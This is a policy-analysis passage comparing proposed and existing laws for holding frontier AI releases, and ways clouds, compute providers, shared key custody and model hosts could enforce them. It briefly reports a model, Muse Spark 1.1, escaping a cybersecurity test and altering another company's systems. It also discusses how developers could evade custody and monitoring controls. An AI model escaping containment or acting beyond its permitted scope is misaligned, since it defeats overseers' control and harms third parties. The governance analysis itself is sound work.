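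The laws differ most in what happens when officials don't act. Under most of the US proposals, a developer can launch unless an official stops it in time. In China, a service can't launch until the regulator clears it, so a slow regulator prolongs the hold.

To test these laws on one case, suppose an outside evaluator finds on a Tuesday that a hosted model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer disputes the finding and still plans to launch on Friday.

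### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license private evaluators and require each of the largest developers to hire one. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In the example, the referral could arrive as late as Friday, the day of the launch. The bill's emergency section doesn't bar the developer from launching while the Secretary considers a referral.

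The bill lets the Secretary act quickly once they know of the danger. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent, and the order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. They can skip that step if the danger leaves no time for it, but must explain why in writing.

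A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on the first day and the decision comes on day 31, the Secretary has a week to replace the provisional order with a final one, or the hold ends on day 38. An official who stalls loses the hold, because the Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the hearing and can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts.

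A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that the risk is imminent. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding. Without a renewal, the longest possible hold is 135 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the evidence and show that it is "adequate", a word the bill doesn't define. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department would in effect judge its own order. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, that review never happens, so the Secretary could impose a 30-day hold without defending it before a judge unless the developer raised a constitutional claim.

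After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The hold continues unless the court suspends it. To win, the developer must show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a test under which judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

Under the bill, a developer that defies an order could be fined $10 million a day, half of what the developer in the earlier example earns from an early launch. If the government shows that a developer has broken an order or is about to, a judge must order it to comply, and the developer can't use that proceeding to challenge the validity of a final order. People who wilfully break an order, or direct others to, could face up to ten years in prison.

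An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade it, which might include a cloud platform. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining a held model and launching it under another name.

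The bill's emergency section would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The bill might not have stopped the June order against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's stated reason was the risk of foreign military use. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's limits could give a similar reason.

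The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If training becomes more efficient, a developer could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and the Secretary would have no emergency power over it.

### A judge first

Anthropic's AEGIS draft would also have evaluators report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could not suspend the model itself but would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington to do so, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency or official could independently halt the model's development, release or internal use.

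In the pathogen case, the department might have a day or less to prepare. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days and can usually be extended once for the same length, for a total of 28 days, almost a 30-day hold. Proving the case would be harder than getting a quick ruling. The department would need to convince a judge with no technical background and no duty to defer to officials that there was an imminent mass-casualty risk, and its only evidence might be one evaluator's report.

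The draft would protect developers much better against what happened in June, when Anthropic had hours to respond and no hearing. It would also help a developer that had hidden the evidence, because a judge will tend to refuse the order if the proof is weak.

The evaluators would have a conflict of interest. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the pay didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have some reason not to report a danger that would delay its client's launch.

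AEGIS would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full power to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Whether the company has changed its position depends on whether the draft counts as a strong federal law. Critics of the draft's threshold and burden of proof think it is not strong enough.

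### Orders after an incident

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could do nothing before Friday, because the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after a covered incident. The Secretary could then order the developer to cut off particular accounts, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. The U.S. House text requires the response to be proportionate to the incident but sets no expiry date for an order.

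The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order, so the developer could be offline for months while it contested the order.

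The bill's most useful idea for enforcement is that developers would have to build and maintain a way to shut a model down before anyone orders a shutdown. They would also have to confirm that they had carried out an order, and officials would check through audits, usage data or inspections. An order would achieve little if the developer had no quick way to carry it out, or if nobody outside could tell whether it had. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, which, if imposed in full, would just cancel the daily gain in the earlier example.

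This bill probably does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because the bill applies only if the company offers the technology to others.

### Access before release, with and without a veto

Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the developer would not need approval afterwards or have to fix what the NSA found. A developer that did not provide this access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That minimum is 0.5% of the daily revenue in the earlier example.

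The part of Warner's package that creates an AI risk board (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Defining models by capability avoids the problem of a fixed computing threshold, but a developer could dispute whether its model qualifies, and 21 days leave little time to settle the dispute.

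A required access period works as a short hold even if nobody can extend it, because the developer can't lawfully launch until it ends. It would have solved the timing problem in the pathogen case, since officials would have known about the model weeks before Friday. They would still need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act to keep the model off the market after the period ended.

OpenAI's own proposal has the same gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint that the company published in June. It would make testing by CAISI mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could launch if the testers missed their deadline. Khan notes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

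Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing by the Energy Department a condition of release. The bill also starts at 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). The bill appears to require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so it may delay a model without giving anyone the power to refuse its release.

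Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a more powerful Senate bill, which would let the government block an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be, and they had published no text as of mid-September.

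The draft's power to block would apply before release. Its duty of care would mostly matter when someone sues after a harm, although the threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand. The duty could also make a hold easier to justify, because officials could point to a specific precaution that the developer had failed to take.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges" (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The choice matters because whoever runs the tests produces the evidence for holding a release.

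### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, and the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees that day. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had hoped to introduce theirs that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), but senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS). A Republican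 objection blocked an AI safety bill of Warner's in the Senate, and he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Baker Botts noted that AEGIS was still a private draft in early November.

All bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their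 sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself.

The new majority may prefer a stricter default. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which independent audits would verify that a model meets federal safeguards before its release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). In the pathogen case, the developer would have to wait until the model passed, so officials would not have to rush to stop the release. But the framework has no bill text, and an aide told Roll Call that its enforcement was still open to discussion.

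WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that goes well beyond a hold and would ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban needs no procedure for ending a delay, but officials would still have to decide whether a particular model falls under it, and a developer would dispute that decision much as it would dispute a hold.

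Lau and colleagues suggest that states may act before Congress does. California would be especially well placed to do so because several leading developers have their headquarters there. But the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk audits and reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of that clause. Khan warns that overriding state laws before the federal tests and standards exist could leave a period with no working rules.

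### Europe's power to restrict or recall a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need permission to launch a model in Europe, so the Commission has to find a problem and intervene, usually in several steps.

An independent scientific panel can warn the Commission of a danger, or the Commission can investigate a model on its own initiative. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself or through outside experts. It can then talk with the developer, which may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. If that isn't enough, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under the Act, a developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

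The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Act sets no fixed length for a restriction, so the Commission could keep one in place until the developer fixed the problem.

This process suits a model that is already on sale better than one about to launch. The Commission does not appear to have used the power on any model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act in an emergency. The power also applies only to the EU market, so a developer could launch everywhere else, and attackers outside Europe would have the model while European hospitals waited for it. The Act also leaves purely internal use mostly unregulated.

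### Evidence that law moves release dates

Developers have often released models later in Europe than in the United States, and these delays are the best available evidence that law can delay a release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It measured delays against the US release and searched public sources for the most likely reason for each one.

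Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, the study tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Image, audio and live video features met more difficulty than text. The EU and UK have broadly similar laws, but in the study's assessment the EU enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If so, a regulator's conduct can change a release date even where the laws are similar. With only two markets to compare, other differences between them could explain part of the gap in release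 dates.

In most of these cases, developers postponed a launch in one market because they feared legal trouble there, while users elsewhere got the model. They generally weren't obeying an order to wait, so few of these delays were holds in the sense used here. Skipping Europe for two months also costs a developer much less than keeping a finished model from the whole world, so the study provides little evidence about whether a developer would obey a global hold.

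The effect on the most capable models was also small. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited for one such model, Claude 3 Opus. Its web application arrived 71 days late, but European developers could use its API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a public release in either market.

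The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the relevant rules had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also measures delays against the US launch date, so it would not detect a delay that a law caused everywhere at once. It leaves out Chinese developers, and some of its explanations could be wrong, since companies don't always give their real reasons for waiting.

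The study suggests that US security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. The events of June support this. A US order cut European users off from Fable 5 in one evening, while the study found only one case in eight years in which Europeans waited for the highest-ranked model.

### China's clearance before launch

China has the clearest working example of a system that makes developers wait. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general public chatbot. A provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the application, then the national office decides. The company opens the service to the public only after the application clears.

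Baidu's Ernie Bot shows how this can produce a staged release. Baidu opened it to invited users in March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, soon after the rules took effect. The national regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, so a country can run an approval system without stopping the industry. The system probably still delays some products and discourages others.

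Most of the assessment doesn't test for the dangers in the US bills. Under the 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Many of the forbidden topics are political. A model could pass while being very good at finding software flaws, so a record of approvals isn't evidence that China has held back dangerous capabilities.

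China's rules also cover services offered to the public there. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, and they don't clearly stop a developer from publishing weights abroad. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was available worldwide on a US model host on the day its weights came out. The system controls only public services inside the country, but it controls them well, since the state can order companies to suspend a service and app stores to remove it.

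| Law or proposal | Who starts and who decides | What they must show | Speed and length | Appeal | Penalty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary does both | An imminent catastrophic risk | At once, for 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | Department hearing, then a court after a final order | $10 million a day, or prison | Covered |
| AEGIS draft | Commerce asks, a judge decides | An imminent risk from a listed cause | As fast as the court allows | Higher federal courts | Contempt of court | Covered |
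| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary does both | That an incident has happened | At once, with no end date | The Secretary, and a federal appeals court | $20 million a day | Probably not |
| Secure AI Development Act | Automatic for covered models | Nothing | 21 days before release | No approval to contest | At least $100,000 a day | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | The Commission does both | A serious, substantiated concern, for orders to reduce risk | Usually ten working days' notice, with no fixed end | EU courts | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mostly not |
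| China's Interim Measures | The company applies, the regulator decides | The company must show that its service complies | Until clearance | Administrative review | Suspension of the service | Not covered |

None of the US proposals in the table lets an evaluator, a state or a foreign government force federal officials to act. The evaluator in the pathogen case could only report what it found. An administration that thinks such dangers are exaggerated, as Trump does, may not use its power to order a hold.

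### Amodei's proposals and the objections

On 10 June, one day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for binding federal rules. He compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which have to pass safety tests, and wrote that the release of a frontier model that fails should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Two days later, the government withdrew Anthropic's models without any of the procedures he had proposed. The AEGIS draft that followed in October still let the government block a release, but much more of the draft was about limiting how the government could do so.

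In November, as Anthropic put off its next training run, Amodei extended the argument from releases to training in his second essay on pacing the frontier. A power to pause training would deal with dangers that arise before any launch, such as a model escaping during testing. It would be harder to use than a power to hold a release, because officials would have no finished model to examine and would have to rely on earlier models, partial results and the developer's forecasts. A training run is also much easier to hide than a public launch. The FRONTIER Act's power over development could support such a pause, and the Secretary could make it last only until a particular safeguard was in place. AEGIS could allow a court to order one. The EU and Chinese rules barely address training pauses.

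Axios expected the first objection to be that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own lead. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that audits and evaluations could burden a start-up about to reach the frontier. Both plans and the FRONTIER Act reduce the problem by putting most of their continuing duties on large companies. According to Baker Botts, for example, Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers that had very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. However, a small company with a very dangerous model might escape the rules under that exemption.

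Companies can also capture a regulator through its tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable companies, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. They would need more model access, secure computing and skilled staff than the government has now. The FRONTIER Act would keep private evaluators but have Congress's audit office report every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

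The objection that courts are too slow applies more to ordinary lawsuits than to emergency orders, which a judge can issue within hours if officials have the evidence ready. But with open weights, even a few hours can be too long, and the 72 hours that AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act allow evaluators is too long if a developer is about to upload a model. A simple fix would be to bar release from the moment an evaluator tells the developer about an imminent danger until officials have decided what to do, with a limit of perhaps five days. If the evaluator was wrong, the developer would lose at most a few days.

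Political misuse is a more serious worry under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary, a political appointee, must consult the department's AI security official but can ignore the advice. A provisional order against a disfavoured company could last 45 days without ordinary court review and cost the developer in the earlier example $900 million. The department would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. AEGIS prevents most of this by requiring a judge from the start, but this also makes it harder to get an emergency order in good faith.

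A law could combine the speed of an order from the Secretary with the protection of court review. The Secretary could stop a release at once for ten days, and the hold would then end unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. Ten days would be long enough to prepare a case. An unjustified ten-day order would cost the same developer $200 million, less than a quarter of the cost of a full provisional order. The judge could extend the hold if the danger was plausible enough to justify another few weeks of testing, and require detailed proof only for longer holds.

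That would not answer critics who think the harm thresholds would keep officials from acting until it is too late. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this complaint about the FRONTIER Act, under which officials would learn of many incidents, some within 72 hours, but could act only on large dangers. A faster procedure doesn't help if the danger doesn't count as catastrophic or imminent. Congress could instead allow a short first hold when a model fails a capability test or evidence is missing.

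## Clouds, model hosts and the custody of weights

If a developer refuses to carry out a hold ordered by a court or regulator, officials can turn to the companies that run the model, store its files, list its app or supply its chips. Each controls one route between the developer and its users, so a hold works only if officials can block enough of these routes.

Distributors acted quickly when the US government had Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told customers on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to a status notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Vercel, which resells many models through one gateway, announced the same step in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found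 the model working again on Amazon's cloud on 1 July. Because Anthropic itself had asked for the cut-off, the episode doesn't show whether distributors could hold back a developer that kept trying to launch.

### What a cloud platform can see and switch off

A cloud platform that only rents machines to a developer knows who is paying, which chips the developer uses and for how long, but the developer brings its own software. A platform that also sells the model manages the users' accounts and can often store their prompts and the model's answers.

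Google lets customers use what it calls Advanced AI only if they accept an extra contract, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. The category includes all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Under Google Cloud's rules, authorised employees may read prompts its systems flag and ask the customer to explain them. A customer that doesn't fix the problem can lose access to Google's AI platform or to its entire cloud.

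According to AWS (2026), Anthropic designates some models, such as Fable 5.1, as Covered Models and applies its own policies on data retention, safety review and access to them wherever they are offered. AWS News' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 on AWS* (2026) says that customers on Amazon's cloud had to agree to data sharing to use Fable 5, and that Anthropic required 30 days' retention.

These terms deal with customers who misuse a model after its launch. For a hold, the platform's contract with the developer matters more. It could, for example, make listing a new model conditional on a report from a named evaluator, so that the platform could refuse to list the model before then without breaching the contract. A developer that disliked the term could go to another platform, so all the large platforms would need to adopt it. If they agreed among themselves to do so, they would run the same antitrust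 risk as developers who agree to wait. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act could avoid that risk by binding every platform.

### Compute providers as enforcers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed giving compute providers, the companies that supply large amounts of computing power, a formal role in regulating frontier AI. Banks already have a similar role in stopping money laundering, since they must check customers' identities, keep records and block illegal payments.

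The proposal gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they help protect weights from theft. As record-keepers, they log how much computing each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether their computing use matches what they have told regulators. As enforcers, they refuse to run an unlicensed model or cut off customers that break the rules. Amazon acted a little like a verifier in June, when it told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

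The US government had begun to set up record-keeping for cloud companies. Executive Order 14110 directed officials to make these companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer was training a model or running one at scale, and how much computing it had used. Without seeing the customer's code and data, the provider couldn't tell what the developer had trained the model on or whether it had run a particular safety test. These limits make a delayed release hard to enforce from outside. A jump in the computing used to run models could come from an early launch or from heavy testing by the developer's own staff.

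A provider could learn more by checking the weights themselves. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a paper on controlling training data, suggests comparing a hash of the deployed weights with the hash of an approved version. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore be useless, because the developer could change one number in the weights and get a new hash. A list of permitted hashes would work better, but the developer would need fresh approval for every update, including one that improved the safeguards. The check also fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware.

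Some of the largest developers run their own hardware. Google develops Gemini, runs it in its own data centres, sells it through its own cloud and controls the main Android app store, so no independent company is in between to enforce a hold. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to computing that a company supplies to itself. That would close a legal loophole, but the company enforcing the hold would still be the one that wants to launch. They also warned that developers could split their work among several providers or move it to countries with weaker rules.

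Most of that proposal concerned training. A developer with a finished model doesn't need to train it further, so a hold depends on controlling how the model is run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the idea to running models. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict this, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen use technology that major providers already have in production, including account checks, rate limits, regional limits and procedures for suspending a customer or withdrawing a model.

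A method that already exists may still fail against someone who resists it. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 methods adequate against a user with few resources, but rated none adequate, and 17 plainly inadequate, against a state that runs the model itself. Almost all of the methods rely on the operator to report honestly and apply the limits. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked the readiness of seven methods and agreed on five.

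A developer that resists a delay has fewer resources than a state, but if it runs the model in its own data centres, it operates most of the controls. Outside platforms can still limit their own sales. Officials need to know exactly what each control does. For example, a setting in Anthropic's service lets a customer keep processing inside the United States, but it wouldn't stop people in other countries from receiving the answers. To withhold a model from one country, a platform has to check where its customers are.

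### When the distributor resists

A platform usually gains less from an early launch than the developer does. Suppose it sold all of the $20 million a day in the earlier example and kept a quarter. Launching 30 days early would earn it $150 million, so a quarter of the expected penalty would be enough to deter it. It may also have thousands of other customers and some large government contracts to protect. But a platform has much more to gain if it owns a stake in the developer or has built its own product on the model.

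Microsoft was in that position in 2022, as OpenAI's main investor and the owner of the Bing search engine. Microsoft says the two companies set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that reached certain capability thresholds went to the board for review before their first release or a later deployment, and Microsoft names GPT-4 as one of them.

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's summary of the report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

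Earlier reporting supports parts of the story. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found in 2023 that Microsoft had been publicly testing the chatbot the previous November, when it already had problems like those that made news after its launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased model into Bing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release (Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*).

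The most important claim, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, still rests mainly on The New Yorker's reporting. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 doesn't contradict this claim, because the review could have come between the Indian test and the wider release.

If the magazine is right, the board failed because Microsoft could run the model without the board's permission. Lokmat Times, relaying the same Journal report, says that a few Microsoft teams had access to OpenAI's weights. Microsoft also owned the data centres that OpenAI relied on. OpenAI could object or threaten to end the partnership, but it had no practical way to stop the test. The cautious party here was the developer, and an outside evaluator on a similar board would have had even less power.

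### Two keys out of three

Shared custody would give outsiders some of the physical control that the board lacked. The developer would encrypt the finished weights, and the key would be split so that any two of three holders could rebuild it. The holders might be the developer, a government testing centre and an independent evaluator. The developer would need the agreement of at least one outsider to launch, so neither outsider could block a launch alone.

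The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key is treated as a number k, and the person splitting it picks a second number a at random and gives holder number x the value k + ax. These values lie on a straight line, and the key is the line's height at x = 0. If k is 5 and a is 3, the first three holders receive 8, 11 and 14. The first two can together see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they go back one step from 8 and find 5. A single holder can't do this, because a line through one point could have any height at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

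Whoever splits the key sees all of it, so a developer that does the splitting could keep the whole key. To prevent this, the split has to happen inside secure hardware or while the other holders watch.

The number of shares needed for release affects which mistakes are more likely. Suppose the developer always wants to launch, and each outsider independently misjudges a model 10% of the time.

| Release requires | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing a dangerous one |
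|---|---|---|
| The developer and either of two outsiders (two of three) | 1% | 19% |
| The developer and a single outsider (two of two) | 10% | 10% |
| The developer and both outsiders (three of three) | 19% | 1% |

A two-of-three rule therefore makes release easier, because the developer needs only the more lenient outsider to agree. This protects well against a government that blocks a model for political reasons, but poorly against a careless evaluator. The two outsiders could also rebuild the key without the developer, but they couldn't use it if the developer kept the only copy of the encrypted file.

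Once two holders have rebuilt the key and given it to the developer, the developer can keep it, so the holders can't return the release to an earlier stage. To stage the release of a hosted model, they would need to unlock the weights only for particular machines and purposes, which secure hardware could let them do. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't look into. Through attestation, the chip can prove to an outsider what software is running there.

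NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes such a system for AI models. The model's provider encrypts the weights and sets a policy, and the key goes only to a machine that proves it is running approved software on approved hardware. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to refuse the key if the evidence doesn't match, and to record every key release.

NVIDIA's design protects a developer's model from the companies that run it, so the developer decides when to release the key. For a hold, the three holders would have to jointly control the conditions for releasing it. They could first approve software that accepts only customers on a preview list, and later a version without the list. The remaining work looks more like engineering and negotiation than basic research. But in May 2026, none of the four providers in Ansari's review offered this kind of sealed execution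 through its model service, and Ansari expected that adding it could take two or three years.

### The spare copy

Locking the final weights doesn't help if the developer has kept an unencrypted copy from training. Training normally uses unencrypted weights, and developers save copies along the way so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. An outsider can't prove that no such copies exist.

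*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using chips that encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could train and test the model in authorised environments, but couldn't use the weights elsewhere until an oversight body, or several parties together, released a key. This remains a proposal, and it would work only for models trained on such chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping the weights at a few heavily secured sites, but warns that protection from the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

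Other parts of a custody scheme exist as research. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a working prototype of an encrypted file format for weights, but leaves key distribution to other systems. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small set of a model's most important weights as the key, so a stolen copy works badly without them. It leaves for future work how several parties could share that key.

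An older idea is to split the model instead of a key. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) divided a model's parameters among several parties and measured how much training one party would need to restore the model's performance without the rest. The difficulty depended more on the type and position of the missing parameters than on their number. A developer has the training data and computing power to attempt this retraining, so a split would have to withhold the parts that are hardest to retrain. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed shared control of models as unsolved. Nobody appears to have used a two-of-three scheme to hold back a frontier model.

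Even if the developer kept a spare copy of the weights, shared custody could discourage a public launch. If the model went on sale when no two holders had used their shares, the developer would have no innocent explanation. A custody contract could require the developer to pay a large sum, set in advance, if this happened, so the other holders would not have to prove how much harm the launch had done. The contract would be much less useful against a developer that quietly used its copy internally.

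### Sites that host downloads

A model host can see the files, the account that uploaded them and roughly how often people download them, but not what anyone does with a copy. Its best chance to enforce a hold is after the upload and before the page goes public. A host could keep very large new models private for a few days while it checked whether a regulator or evaluator had objected. Its terms of service could allow this, but a host that did it alone might lose developers to a faster competitor.

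Officials have considered making such delays compulsory. *Policy Approaches*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, listed mandated staged release among the options, along with bans on wide distribution of weights, export controls and licences. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

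Models have become far more capable since then, and the argument has started again. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, weeks after it had opened the model to the public. It also planned to release the weights of a later version. An order to Meta would be the simplest way to hold those weights back, since Meta is a US company. If that order failed, a host would be the last company able to stop the upload from going public, but Meta could bypass the host by posting the files on its own site.

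After publication, a host has to deal with altered copies as well as the original. People fine-tune a model, merge it with others or compress it, then upload the result under a new name. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation of the original is weak evidence about these versions. A host that searched only for exact copies of a held file would miss nearly all the altered ones.

The host's location matters too. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* notes that Hugging Face, which distributes models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, is based in New York. A US court or agency could therefore order Hugging Face to remove a Moonshot model, even though it couldn't order Moonshot to withhold it. Removal would inconvenience many American users for a while, but Moonshot could offer the same file from a server in China.

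### App stores

App stores control one popular way to reach a hosted model. Apple and Google can see who publishes an app and how many people install it, though not normally what users type into it. They can refuse a new app, block an update or remove an existing app. But a developer can still offer its model through a website or an API. It may also be able to release a new model without updating its app, by connecting the existing app to a different model on its servers.

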